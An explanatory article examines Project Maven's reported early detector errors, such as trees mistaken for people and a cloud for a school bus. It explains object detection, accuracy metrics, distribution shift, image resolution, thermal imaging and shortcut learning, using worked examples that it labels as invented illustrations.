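# Trees mistaken for people: how military object detectors fail outside their training data

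## The reported errors and how an object detector works

Project Maven is a United States Department of Defense program that applies machine learning to military imagery. Robert Work, then the deputy secretary of defense, founded it in April 2017. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan directed the project, and Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, ran it day to day. At the time, American drones were filming far more than analysts could watch. Allen (2017) described a team of analysts working around the clock to get through a fraction of the data from one drone. Maven was meant to take over the dullest part of that work, counting people and cars, with an object detector. An object detector is a model that draws boxes on an image and gives each box a class, such as "person" or "vehicle", and a score between 0 and 1.

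The early detectors made some strange mistakes, which the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson collected in her book *Project Maven* (2026). In Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026), she listed three: detectors identified trees as people, rocks as buildings, and a cloud as a school bus. She gave no places or dates on air, but a review of her book, *The AI that transformed American warfare* (2026), places the cloud errors in counter-terrorism operations in Somalia in 2017 and the tree and rock errors in Afghanistan in 2018. Manson mentioned one cloud and the review mentions "clouds", so it is hard to tell whether that error happened once or regularly.

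Manson said the models were first trained on civilian images and could pick out the tiers of a wedding cake, a bridal veil or a groom's suit before the project repurposed them for the battlefield. Government Executive's *The Pentagon's New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) reported that the training used thousands of hours of archived battlefield video from drones in the Middle East. These accounts can both be true, because engineers commonly train a network first on a large collection of everyday photographs, which are plentiful, and then on a smaller set from the task at hand. Allen put Maven's own set at more than 150,000 hand-labelled images by December 2017. But Manson told The Wire China that the years of old footage the team first had access to, stored in cupboards, proved unusable. That is hard to reconcile with the thousands of hours reported in 2017,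 so it is uncertain how much drone video had gone into the models that reached Somalia.

The label "school bus" is a small clue that the model may have kept some civilian classes from earlier training on ImageNet, a public photograph collection on which many vision models of the period began their training. ImageNet has "school bus" and "groom" among its thousand categories, and it is hard to see why anyone would want to detect school buses in a Somali drone feed. This is a guess, since the interviews and reviews do not name the collection used.

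### How good the evidence is

All of this rests on testimony and on papers that outsiders cannot see. Pollard writes in *Guns Don't Kill People…And Neither Do Robots (Yet)*, a review of the book, that Manson drew on more than two hundred insiders and opponents, along with internal documents, emails and notes. That is a broad base for a program with a classified budget, but it is hard to check. Kraus (2026) notes in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* that Maven has for years been exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, the law through which reporters request government records. Kraus also raises the possibility that Manson sometimes received a curated view of the project. This worry applies less to embarrassing stories than to flattering ones, but it still applies, because a comic beginning does no harm to a program that later succeeded. Manson told The Wire China that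 Cukor, the book's central figure, never gave her operational details, so the stories about trees and clouds presumably come from other people or from documents.

None of the frames seems to be public, nor does any error table or test report from 2017 or 2018. Manson told The Wire China that before her reporting there were no public raw examples of how an algorithm fared in war. Her verbal descriptions are good evidence that such errors happened, because people who built and used the system had little reason to invent them, but they are weak evidence of how often. Nobody outside the project can say whether the tree stood alone or in a thicket, whether the camera recorded daylight or heat, what score the detector gave, or how many other trees in the same footage it left unmarked.

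### The two accuracy figures

Government Executive reported in December 2017 that a few days into a trial, Maven's software correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60 percent of the time, and that just over a week in, after several software updates, the figure had risen to around 80 percent. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeated the 80 percent figure as an "accuracy rate", but it credited Defense One, which ran the same report, so it is not independent confirmation. Kraus, summarising Manson's book, writes in his passage on Somalia that Maven's detections were incorrect more than half the time.

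These figures may come from different trials. Government Executive reported a trial at an undisclosed location in the Middle East, using video from a small ScanEagle drone, while Manson puts the first deployment at Baledogle, in Somalia. Alternatively, one account may be imprecise about the location. The dates may also differ, since the 80 percent figure is for software that the team had refined six times in about eight days, while it is unclear what period "more than half the time" covers.

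Neither figure comes with a definition, which is a bigger problem. "Correct 80 percent of the time" could mean that the detector found 80 of every 100 people who were there, or that 80 of every 100 boxes it drew were labeled correctly. A detector can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. Manson told The Wire China that the people who ran Maven also struggled to work out how to test an algorithm's accuracy, partly because they had no baseline for humans. Nobody had measured how often an analyst at the same screen missed a person or mistook a bush for one.

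Early praise for the software is inconclusive. Allen, writing within weeks of the first deployment, reported that users in military intelligence strongly favoured it, but he gave no error figures, and the operators in Somalia whom Manson describes disconnected it. These may have been different users, and the software could have impressed its sponsors in December but still annoyed the analysts who worked with it. Knowing what a detector computes helps explain what the percentages could mean.

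### From a video frame to a labelled box

In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson illustrated the technology with a well-known demonstration that the Maven team used. James Bond rides a motorbike through a market while labels such as "motorbike", "vehicle" and "basket" appear over the scene. Maven's exact designs are not public, but most detectors of 2017 followed the same general sequence, described below.

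A basic detector takes a single still image as input and processes each frame of a video separately. The image is a grid of numbers, with three per pixel for a colour camera and usually one for a thermal camera. The software often shrinks the frame to save computation. If a frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels is reduced to 960 by 540, a person who was 20 pixels tall becomes 10 pixels tall.

Next, a convolutional neural network turns the pixels into features. It slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. At every position, it multiplies each filter's weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the results. This produces a map of where a certain pattern occurs, such as a vertical edge. Later layers apply more filters to these maps, so their outputs respond to combinations of patterns over wider patches. After many layers, a list of several hundred numbers summarises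 each block of perhaps 16 by 16 pixels and its surroundings. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the gap between the network's outputs and the boxes that human labellers drew, so no programmer has to write a rule for what a person looks like.

The detector uses the features to produce candidate boxes. Faster R-CNN, an influential design from 2015, places template boxes of various sizes and shapes at every position on the feature grid, then computes how to shift and stretch each one to fit whatever is there. The 960-by-540 frame gives a grid of about 60 by 34 positions. With nine templates at each, that makes 18,360 candidates, nearly all of which cover sand, walls or vegetation. If one candidate in a thousand wrongly passed all the later steps, the operator would get about 18 false boxes on every frame. Faster R-CNN discards most candidates in a first stage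 and examines the rest in a second, while YOLO, a faster family of detectors, does everything in one pass.

Each surviving candidate then receives class scores. The network computes one raw number *z* per class, and many designs convert these numbers into scores that add up to 1 with the softmax function:

score of class *k* = exp(*z_k*) / (sum of exp(*z_j*) over all classes *j*)

In such designs, one of the classes is "background", which covers everything outside the detector's target classes. If those targets are people, vehicles and buildings, background includes trees. Such a detector cannot output "tree". It can only handle a tree correctly by giving "background" a high score and "person", "vehicle" and "building" low ones. When a detector reported a tree as a person, the "person" score of some box around that tree was high enough to pass the next step.

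In that step, the software drops every box whose best score for a target class falls below a chosen threshold, such as 0.5. The threshold probably explains one of the first complaints from Somalia, which was that the markings flickered. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that this happened because the software assessed each frame separately and detected the object in some frames but not others. With a threshold of 0.5, a man who scores 0.53, 0.48 and 0.55 over three frames loses his box in the second frame and regains it in the third, although he has hardly moved. Manson also said the software was picking up everything. Either a low threshold or a model that gave high scores to the wrong things would do that, and her description does not distinguish between them.

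A detector usually places several overlapping boxes on one object, so the software has to remove the duplicates. The standard measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. It ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. The usual procedure, non-maximum suppression, keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box of the same class whose IoU with it exceeds a set limit, and repeats with the boxes that remain. This removes duplicates but does not correct wrong labels, so a tree with eight "person" boxes still ends up with one. The procedure can also delete a correct box when two people stand close together.

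The detector outputs a short list of boxes, each with four coordinates, a class and a score. The display draws the boxes over the video. Government Executive reported that Maven was also linked to Minotaur, a Navy and Marine Corps application that computed the map position of a detected object. A tree mistaken for a person could therefore be marked on a map as a person at a specific location.

### Counting right and wrong boxes

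Testers score a detector by comparing its boxes with boxes that people drew by hand on the same images. A detection usually counts as correct if the class matches and the IoU with the hand-drawn box is at least 0.5. A false positive is a detection where no object of that class exists, such as a "person" box on a tree. A missed detection is an object of a target class that the detector does not report.

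The overlap rule penalizes a position error more heavily on small objects. Suppose a person seen from a drone fills a box 10 pixels wide and 20 high, and the detector's box is the right size but 5 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 100 square pixels and together cover 300, so the IoU is 0.33. The scoring software counts a false positive and a missed detection, although the person is there and any analyst would have accepted the box. The same 5-pixel error on a truck 100 pixels wide and 50 high leaves an IoU of 0.90. An unknown part of a bad score on drone footage can therefore come from imprecise boxes rather than from trees mistaken for people.

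Precision is the share of reported detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector reports. In a hypothetical frame with five people in scrubland, the detector reports ten "person" boxes at a threshold of 0.5. Four are on people and six are on trees, and the fifth person gets no box. The table ranks the ten boxes by score and shows the cumulative precision and recall after each one.

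| Rank | Score | What the box holds | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | person | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.91 | tree | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.88 | person | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.80 | person | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.74 | tree | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.70 | tree | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 7 | 0.66 | tree | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 0.61 | person | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.57 | tree | 0.44 | 0.80 |
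| 10 | 0.52 | tree | 0.40 | 0.80 |

Over the whole list, the software finds four of the five people, a recall of 80 percent, and four of its ten detections are correct, a precision of 40 percent. An official who had only the recall figure could truthfully report that the software found people 80 percent of the time, while an analyst who had seen six of the ten boxes drawn around trees could truthfully report that most detections were wrong. This invented example illustrates how Maven's two figures could both be accurate, but it isn't evidence that they arose this way.

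The threshold moves both ratios. At 0.75 only the first four boxes remain, precision rises to 75 percent and recall drops to 60. So a team can improve either figure in an afternoon without improving the model, and a percentage without its threshold says little. (The tree with a score of 0.91 survives the change.)

Precision also depends on the place. In a valley with five people and twice as many trees of the same kind, the same detector would produce about twelve false boxes instead of six. Its precision would fall to 25 percent because there are more trees, while its recall would stay at 80 percent.

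Accuracy in the everyday sense, the share of all answers that are right, works poorly for detectors because there is no natural way to count the places where the software correctly drew no box. If a tester counted each of the 18,360 candidates as an answer, accuracy would be above 99.9 percent despite the six false boxes and one missed person. This is a good reason to distrust an accuracy figure given without a definition.

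Researchers mostly report mean average precision, or mAP, which does not depend on any one threshold. For a single class, average precision is roughly the area under the curve of precision plotted against recall as the threshold is lowered. A simple way to compute it is to take the precision at each rank where a new real object is found, enter zero for each object that is never found, and average these values. For the table, that gives (1.00 + 0.67 + 0.75 + 0.50 + 0) / 5, or about 0.58. The common benchmarks smooth the curve first and get slightly different values. mAP is the mean of the average precisions of all classes. COCO, the best-known benchmark of everyday photographs, also averages over ten overlap limits from 0.50 to 0.95, which rewards tight boxes.

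mAP works well for comparing two models on the same set of images. It is less useful for predicting what will appear on a screen in Afghanistan, where the detector runs at a single confidence threshold and some classes matter more than others. For example, a detector with average precisions of 0.9 for vehicles, 0.9 for buildings and 0.3 for people has an mAP of 0.7, which hides how poorly it detects people.

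Errors in the hand-drawn boxes distort all of these measures. Maven's first labellers were volunteers from the military services, and Manson told The Wire China that their work was neither good enough nor consistent; some got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the imagery. If a labeller misses a person under a tree and the detector finds them, the scoring software counts the correct box as a false positive. If a labeller marks a bush as a person, the error affects both training and scoring.

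### Training distribution and distribution shift

Each of these numbers describes how a detector performed on a particular set of images, and it matters how those images relate to the ones used in training. The training distribution is the range of scenes, objects and conditions from which the training images came. Allen said that Maven's had to cover, among other things, different altitudes, image resolutions, viewing angles and densities of objects in the frame.

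Let *x* be an image and *y* the correct boxes and classes for it. The training data follow a joint distribution P_train(*x*, *y*), and the data from a mission follow another, P_use(*x*, *y*). Distribution shift means that the two differ. Strictly speaking, they always do, because no two days of filming match. In practice, an image counts as out of distribution only if it differs from the training images in a way that can change the model's performance.

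Shanahan described such a shift when discussing the December 2017 trial. He told Government Executive that the training video came from elsewhere and that the new location had more scrub brush, fewer buildings, and animals that had not appeared in certain videos. These changes are of more than one kind, and each kind has different effects.

Sometimes the background changes while the people and vehicles look as they did in training. The scene may have more scrub, for example, or green jungle instead of dusty ground, a change that later cut the models' success rate in the Philippines. Unfamiliar vegetation can add false positives and hide real people.

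A changed object still belongs to a target class but no longer looks like the training examples. In Ukraine, for example, Maven's models failed on tanks that had lost their turrets. The detector usually misses a changed object or assigns it the wrong class.

A wholly new object is of a kind that does not appear in the training images, like Shanahan's animals. If it belongs to none of the target classes, the detector should output no box. But the network was not trained on any examples of that kind labeled "background", and its weights will still produce some set of scores.

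Maven's team gave little weight to any of this when it chose a site. Manson told Hendrix that the team chose Somalia partly because a failure there would upset few people, and because someone on the project knew a commander. She did not mention any similarity between Somalia and the training footage.

An odd error does not prove distribution shift. Detectors also produce false positives on images from their own training distribution, and some of the trees Maven mistook for people may have been ordinary errors. To establish a shift, testers need error rates on both familiar and new terrain, measured with the same threshold and scoring rules, and nobody has published such a pair for 2017 or 2018. The rise from 60 to 80 percent in about eight days suggests a shift, since Shanahan said those days were for adjusting to local conditions. This evidence is weaker because it is unclear whether the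 team scored the later versions on footage it had not just used to refine them.

An outsider also can't sort the three famous errors by kind, because the kind depends on the training footage. An Afghan tree counts as changed background if the footage contained other trees from other angles, and as a new object if it contained none. The distinction hardly matters for a model trained on wedding photographs, because both the people and the background look different from a drone. A wedding guest photographed at eye level fills much of the picture, while a man seen from above may cover a few dozen pixels and show little more than his head, shoulders and shadow, on ground unlike any in the wedding photographs.

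## Why a tree and a person can look alike in the image

From several kilometres away, a camera may record too little detail for a detector to tell a man from a bush. The public accounts of Maven give no altitudes or lens settings for Somalia or Afghanistan, so the example below uses an invented but plausible camera.

The camera's image is 1,920 pixels wide, and its zoom lens has a field of view of 2 degrees. At a distance of 5 km it covers a scene this wide:

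width = 2 × 5,000 m × tan(1°) ≈ 175 m

Each pixel covers about 9 cm. A standing person 1.75 m tall and half a metre wide, seen side-on, fills about 19 by 5 pixels. If the software shrinks the frame to a width of 640 pixels before detection, each pixel covers 27 cm and the person fills only about 6 by 2. The table also includes a shrub 1.5 m tall and 0.8 m across, and the shadows on flat ground when the sun is 15 degrees above the horizon.

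| Object and view, at 5 km | Pixels in the full frame | Pixels after shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| Person, side-on | 19 × 5 | 6 × 2 |
| Shrub, side-on | 16 × 9 | 5 × 3 |
| Person, from directly above | 5 × 3 | 2 × 1 |
| Shrub, from directly above | 9 × 9 | 3 × 3 |
| Person's shadow, from directly above | 72 × 5 | 24 × 2 |
| Shrub's shadow, from directly above | 62 × 9 | 21 × 3 |

Seen side-on in the full frame, the person and the shrub have different outlines, since the person is almost four times as tall as he is wide and the shrub is less than twice as tall as it is wide. After the image is shrunk, they differ by one pixel each in height and width, and a patch of sunlight on the shrub could remove that difference. The network described earlier summarises blocks of perhaps 16 by 16 pixels. The shrunken person takes up 12 of the 256 pixels in such a block, so the features at his position mostly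 describe the ground and plants around him.

Real drone images are often not much sharper. *Correctness Metric Matters* (Zhang and Su, 2026) measured the people in HIT-UAV, a public collection of thermal images from drones flying at 60 to 130 m. The median person fills a box 12 pixels wide and 19 high, and the smallest fills one about 4 by 12.

In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026) show how much a target's size in pixels can affect detection. Their detector, which looked for small flying drones in thermal video, missed 34 percent of targets with an area of 256 to 1,024 pixels, 45 percent of those between 64 and 256, and 71 percent of those below 64. It also missed many of the few larger targets, probably because the training data contained hardly any. They trace the 71 percent to the network's design. Its finest feature grid has one cell for every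 8 by 8 pixels, so the smallest targets do not fill a single cell. The percentages won't apply to people, but the same grid would be too coarse for a person of 12 pixels.

### The Johnson criteria

Long before they had neural networks, armies wanted to know how much detail a viewer needs. The usual answer comes from John Johnson, who worked on night-vision equipment for the US Army and published his criteria in 1958. He expressed the sharpness of a target as the number of cycles (pairs of one dark and one light bar) that a viewer could resolve across it. A cycle takes at least two pixels. *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria* (Sjaardema, Smith and Birch, 2015) describes how later researchers revised his values, for instance in ACQUIRE, a 1990 model for newer thermal cameras. Each number below is the count of cycles at which a group of observers succeeds half the time.

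| Task | Johnson, 1958 | ACQUIRE, 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: something of military significance is there | 1.0 ± 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Orientation: which way it faces | 1.4 ± 0.35 | not used |
| Classification: which broad class of vehicle it is | not used | 1.5 |
| Recognition: what kind of object it is, such as a jeep or a tank | 4.0 ± 0.8 | 3.0 |
| Identification: which member of the class it is | 6.4 ± 1.5 | 6.0 |

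Johnson counted cycles across the narrowest side of the target. The person 5 pixels wide therefore gets 2.5 cycles, enough for detection but too few for reliable recognition. A formula that Lawson and Johnson published in 1974 turns the count into a probability:

P = (N / N50)^E / (1 + (N / N50)^E), where E = 2.7 + 0.7 × (N / N50)

Here N is the number of cycles on the target and N50 is the value from the table. With N = 2.5 and N50 = 4.0, the chance of recognition is about 19 percent. After the image is shrunk, N is 1. A viewer would then detect that something was there half the time, but would recognize it as a person only about 2 percent of the time.

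ACQUIRE also takes the target's height into account, normally by using the square root of height times width. The same person then spans 4.9 cycles in the full frame and 1.7 after shrinking, which gives recognition probabilities of 87 and 15 percent. The two versions' estimates for one target, 19 and 87 percent, are so far apart that the criteria are too rough to determine how many pixels a standing person needs. Both versions do predict that shrinking the frame removes most of the chance of recognition.

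Johnson meant his numbers as a rough guide for his own branch of the Army, and Sjaardema and colleagues list many factors the numbers leave out. He ignored clutter, the other objects that complicate a scene. In experiments by Schmieder and Weathersby in 1983, observers needed 0.5 cycles to detect half the targets in plain scenes and 2.5 in cluttered ones. But vegetation does not always make the task harder. Erickson and Hemingway found in 1970 that about 20 percent more observers detected vehicles in foliage than on sand. Results also vary from person to person, with individual scores ranging from 50 to 97 percent in a 1969 test with letters and digits.

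The formula only covers cases where a target is present, so it can't estimate how often a viewer mistakes a bush for a man. This is its most serious limitation in explaining Maven's errors. The criteria also describe human vision, and a neural network could need more or fewer pixels than a person does.

### Angle, shadow, blur and compression

A standing person is easiest to distinguish from a bush when viewed from the side. When the camera points 60 degrees below the horizon, the person's height covers about 10 pixels instead of 19. From directly above, only the head and shoulders are visible. A round bush's shape changes much less with the angle, so the two look more alike from a steep angle, where the person no longer appears upright.

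Shadows can partly compensate for how little of a person is visible from above. The length of a shadow on flat ground is the object's height divided by the tangent of the sun's elevation, so at 15 degrees a person 1.75 m tall casts a shadow of 6.5 m. From above, the shadow covers far more pixels than the person and has roughly the outline of a standing figure, but a thin tree or a fence post casts a similar shadow. Shadows also nearly disappear around midday in the tropics, so a detector trained on morning footage may have learned to rely on a cue that is missing at noon.

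The image blurs if the camera or the person moves while the shutter is open. Each pixel of the example camera spans about a thousandth of a degree. If the camera's aim drifts by 0.2 degrees per second during an exposure of a fiftieth of a second, the blur is nearly 4 pixels long, which is most of the person's width. A walking man moves less than 3 cm in that time, or a third of a pixel, so nearly all of the blur comes from the aircraft. Blur seems to do more harm than noise (grain). When Air Force photo-interpreters rated 250 military scenes for Burke in 1981, adding blur to a noisy image lowered their ratings much more than adding noise to a blurry one.

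A drone then has to compress its video to fit a radio link. Common methods divide each frame into small blocks, describe each block as a mixture of smooth and fine patterns, and store the fine ones coarsely or drop them. The twigs at the edge of a shrub and the gap between a distant man's legs are both fine patterns, so strong compression can turn the shrub and the man into the same upright smudge. Lenhard and colleagues found that motion blur and compression made their detector lose targets intermittently, but did not measure how much each contributed.

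### Heat that looks like a body

Colour cameras work poorly in the dark. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026), a benchmark for search-and-rescue drones by two authors at a high school, reports that detection found 2 of the 759 people in 300 real night images. At night, drones therefore rely on thermal cameras, which record the infrared radiation that every object emits. Warmer objects emit more, so a person usually appears as a bright shape against a darker background.

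A thermal image has no colour and little texture, so it lacks the patterns that distinguish bark, leaves and clothing in daylight. The remaining cues are outline and brightness. A tree trunk 40 cm thick has about the same outline as a standing person, and after sunset it can have a similar brightness. Thick trunks and boulders release the day's heat over hours and stay warmer than the ground around them, while grass and thin leaves cool quickly because they store little heat for their surface area.

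Fieldwork with drones supports this. In *An Evaluation of the Factors Affecting ‘Poacher’ Detection with Drones*, people who checked thermal footage by eye found the test subjects significantly more often at dawn than at dusk. The paper suggests that rocks and trees had warmed during the day, so viewers at dusk may have confused the subjects with rocks, trees and paths that also looked white. The experiment did not isolate this cause, but it is consistent with the landscape cooling overnight. *Evaluating Thermal Infrared Drone Flight Parameters on Spider Monkey Detection* reports a similar effect from direct sun, which can heat leaves and branches to the temperature of the animals and cause both false positives and missed detections. In a Korean survey from 2025, *Estimating the density of raccoon dogs (Nyctereutes procyonoides) and water deer*, some of the supposed animals turned out to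 be waste material.

The opposite problem is thermal crossover, when an object and its background give off the same amount of infrared radiation and the contrast between them disappears. This typically happens twice a day. Suppose the surface of a clothed person stays near 30 °C while desert sand warms from 15 °C at dawn to 50 °C in the afternoon. The person looks brighter than the sand in the early morning, blends into it as it passes 30 °C, looks darker than it at midday, and blends in again as it cools in the evening. Boulders and trees cross over at other times, so a boulder may stand out clearly beside a man who blends into the sand, and one frame can contain both a missed detection and a false positive.

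Lenhard and colleagues found that their detector missed 38 percent of targets without thermal crossover and 65 percent of those with it. The targets were drones in flight, and the frames with crossover may have been harder in other ways, so the gap is only a rough guide to how crossover affects the detection of people on the ground.

The camera's processing makes brightness an even poorer clue. A thermal sensor typically measures in 12 to 16 bits, while the video has 8, or 256 shades. Automatic gain control stretches the range in each frame across those shades. On a hillside with temperatures from 10 to 19 °C, the simplest kind of stretching makes the warmest boulder white. If a person with a surface temperature of 28 °C walks into the frame, they become white and the boulder drops to mid-grey. A detector that receives only the 8-bit frames cannot tell from brightness alone whether a white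 shape is at 19 or 28 °C. Lenhard and colleagues also found a sequence in which their detector lost a drone after a sudden change of contrast, although the drone was still visible.

### Which objects detectors take for people

Pedestrian detectors sometimes mistake vegetation for people. In *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?*, Zhang, Benenson and colleagues (2016) examined Checkerboards, then the best detector on a benchmark of video from a car driving around Los Angeles. At a threshold that gave one false positive per ten images, they sorted 402 false positives by hand into eleven types. The most common errors were boxes around background with no person in them, mainly vertical structures, tree leaves and traffic lights. The rest were badly placed or duplicate boxes on real people, or came from mistakes in the hand-drawn reference boxes.

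They concluded that the detector needed more "vertical context", meaning a view of the larger structure around a bounding box and an estimate of height. A pole or trunk looks like a person mainly when the box contains only a person-length section of it. The tree detectors in *Multimodal Urban Tree Detection from Satellite and Street-Level Imagery* (2026) made a similar mistake, tending to mark poles as trees when a real canopy stood behind them.

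Checkerboards used hand-designed filters and a set of decision trees rather than a neural network, so its errors are not direct evidence about Maven's software. But *Taking a Deeper Look at Pedestrians* (2015) found much the same with convolutional networks. Ignoring every false positive that touched a real person improved the miss rate by only about 2 percentage points, so almost all the false positives that affected it were pieces of background.

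Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, judged background and placement errors equally important. The two results are compatible because they also scored detectors at much stricter thresholds, down to one false positive in 10,000 images. Background errors dominate at looser thresholds, but at the stricter ones the remaining errors are often confident second boxes on real people.

They expected blur and poor contrast to explain why the detector gave small pedestrians low scores, but found no correlation with either and concluded that the difficulty was the small number of pixels. This is evidence against blur as the cause, at least in street video. They also asked people to mark pedestrians in the same single frames, shown in random order. Detectors set to find about 95 percent of pedestrians made ten times as many errors as the people did, so the images must have contained information that the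 detectors failed to use. Maven had no such human baseline, and the people in its footage may have been much smaller, so it is unclear how many of the trees it mistook for people would have fooled an analyst too.

The closest public parallel to Maven's errors in aerial images comes from the search for Patricia Wu-Murad, a hiker who went missing in the mountains of southern Japan. Manzini and Murphy (2023), in *Open Problems in Computer Vision for Wilderness SAR*, trained a neural detector on HERIDAL, a set of aerial photographs of people in wild terrain. On HERIDAL's test images, which they scored after the search, the detector had a precision of 78.6 percent and a recall of 84.0 percent. During ther search work, they ran it on 18,759 frames. It drew boxes in 1,377 of them, and the researchers checked every one. The detector frequently marked bushes, rocks and branches as people, and it routinely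 missed members of the search team. Together with a less trained version of the same model, it produced four images worth passing on to the searchers. The case confirms that trees and rocks are common false positives, but Manzini and Murphy did not count the errors by type, so it is unclear how common they are.

More recent work suggests that the problem is smaller but remains. *A Full-Stage Refined Proposal Algorithm for Suppressing False Positives* (2025) lists false positives among the most persistent challenges in pedestrian detection. In *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) trained YOLO11n, a small current detector, on HIT-UAV and tested it on recordings left out of training. It found 54.5 percent of the people and produced about one false positive in every seven frames.

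Part of the trouble with such small targets is the scoring, as the earlier example of a misplaced 10-by-20-pixel box suggested. Zhang and Su looked at detections on HIT-UAV that their software had matched to a real person but overlapped the hand-drawn box too little to count as correct. Measured by distance instead of overlap, 83.8 percent of them were close enough. Those errors would not bother an analyst, unlike a box on a tree with nobody near it.

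### What more pixels, sensors and frames recover

A detector can find a distant person far more often when the software keeps more of the pixels the camera recorded. Venkat and Anjali filmed one walker from 117.5 m with a camera 3,840 pixels wide and counted how often the person was among the detector's 16 highest-scoring detections. The person was among them in 1.8 percent of samples when the frame was shrunk to 640 pixels, 89.0 percent at 1,280 pixels, and 91.7 percent when the full-resolution frame was cut into 24 tiles and each was processed separately. The last two methods took 4 and 24 times as much computation as the first. The software's shrinking step therefore caused nearly all of the loss at 640 pixels.

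This is a favourable case, because the walker wore red on bright gravel. The count also doesn't measure false positives, since a list of 16 detections can contain the walker and 15 trees. More pixels did not always help. From a height of 9.3 m, the detector found the walker in 3.8 percent of samples with tiles and 69.2 percent with the shrunken frame, perhaps because the person in the tiles looked much larger than the people in the training images. Higher resolution also can't restore missing contrast. When someone in ordinary earth-toned clothes kept still 60 m or more below the drone, the best setting found them in at most 7.5 percent of samples. A bright vest raised that to as much as 100 percent at 90 m, but helped much less at 117 m.

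A second sensor helps when the two cameras make different mistakes. A sun-warmed boulder may look like a body in a thermal image but like a boulder in a colour one. A bush that looks like a man in a colour image may show up no warmer than the grass in a thermal one. In *Robust Algorithms for Drone-Assisted Monitoring of Big Animals*, a survey of elk in Siberia, trees and shrubs hid the animals' outlines in ordinary photographs, while a thermal image of the same forest clearly showed two elk. But snow-covered forest is about the best background for a thermal camera. In Somalia the ground is warm for much of the year, and the colour camera would add little at night.

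Using several frames removes errors that appear in only some of them. On HIT-UAV, Venkat and Anjali gave their own small detector a short memory across frames, which cut false positives from 0.20 to 0.11 per frame without a clear gain in recall. *Edge-Aware Thermal Infrared UAV Swarm Tracking* (2026) describes a tracker for flying drones that reports a target only after later frames confirm it. This suppressed one-frame false positives caused by warm clutter but raised the overall tracking score only from 0.824 to 0.825. Neither method helps much when a tree resembles a man in every frame.

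A new viewpoint is more likely to help, because a trunk that looks like a person from one side may not from another. In *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025), a drone that gets a middling confidence score scans further around the suspected person, and dismisses the detection if the score does not rise. Airborne optical sectioning goes further by combining thermal images from many points along a flight path, so that the ground stays sharp while the leaves above it blur away. Venkat and Anjali call it the strongest approach they know of for detecting people under forest canopy. They cite 17 field experiments by Schedl, Kurmi and Bimber in which a drone found 38 of 42 hidden people with one false alert. That drone flew at about 35 m and 1 m per second, over people who kept still and were warmer than their surroundings. A military drone several kilometres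 from its subjects rarely has the chance to make such a pass.

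## What a network learns in place of the human form

Zhang and colleagues found that detectors made ten times as many errors as people on the same street frames, so a lack of pixels can explain only part of the problem. The detectors may also have learned to respond to something other than a human body. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call this shortcut learning and suggest that many of deep learning's problems are symptoms of it. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) defines it as a network's tendency to learn easier features instead of those that make up the object, as long as the easier ones are enough to classify the training images correctly.

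### Why training rewards a shortcut

The gap that training reduces, between the network's scores and the labels, is called the loss. For a yes-or-no question such as "is this a person?", the usual loss on one image patch is:

loss = −ln(score the network gave to the correct answer)

The network's loss is 0.11 when it gives the correct answer a score of 0.9, and 2.30 when it gives it a score of 0.1. The loss formula has no term for heads, arms or legs. The network can lower its loss by using any cue that helps predict the label, whether or not the cue belongs to the object.

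Suppose a team has 1,000 patches of drone video from dry country, 100 with a person and 900 without. Most of the people look like upright dark shapes on bare yellow soil. A few posts and trees look like that too.

| What the patch contains | Person | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Upright dark shape on yellow soil | 95 | 9 |
| No such shape | 5 | 891 |

A network that ignored the image and always gave "person" a score of 0.10 would have an average loss of 0.325. A network that had learned only the dark shape could give a score of 0.91 (95/104) where the shape appeared and 0.006 (5/896) elsewhere. Its average loss would be 0.062, so this cue removes about four-fifths of the loss. At a threshold of 0.5, its recall would be 95 percent and its precision 91 percent. Learning what a body looks like could correct only the 14 patches that the cue gets wrong, which a large network can memorise instead.

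If the team tested the network on patches held back from the same footage, the result would look just as good, because the shape would predict people about as well there. But in a valley with 5 people and 95 lone trees, all dark and upright on yellow soil, the network would mark all 100 as people. Its precision would fall to 5 percent, unless the team had included such trees in training as hard negatives, labelled "background".

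This shortcut may explain Maven's tree errors, but the project has not published its models or training footage, and too few pixels or careless labels could have produced the same errors. Someone with access to the 2018 footage could test this explanation by checking whether the detector mistook lone trees on bare soil for people more often than trees in a thicket, and whether it missed people who were lying down or standing on dark ground.

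### Texture and local shape

The best-known experiment on shortcuts in image networks set shape against texture. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used style transfer, a method that repaints one image with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 pictures such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Human volunteers and four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet then assigned each picture to one of 16 categories. The standard score for such a test, which *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) sets out, is:

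shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

The formula excludes answers that match neither cue. The volunteers had a shape bias of 95.9 percent. The networks ranged from 17.2 percent for VGG-16 to 42.9 percent for AlexNet, and ResNet-50, one of the most widely used designs of the period, had 22.1 percent. For the cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50's top answer was "Indian elephant", and none of its top three was a cat.

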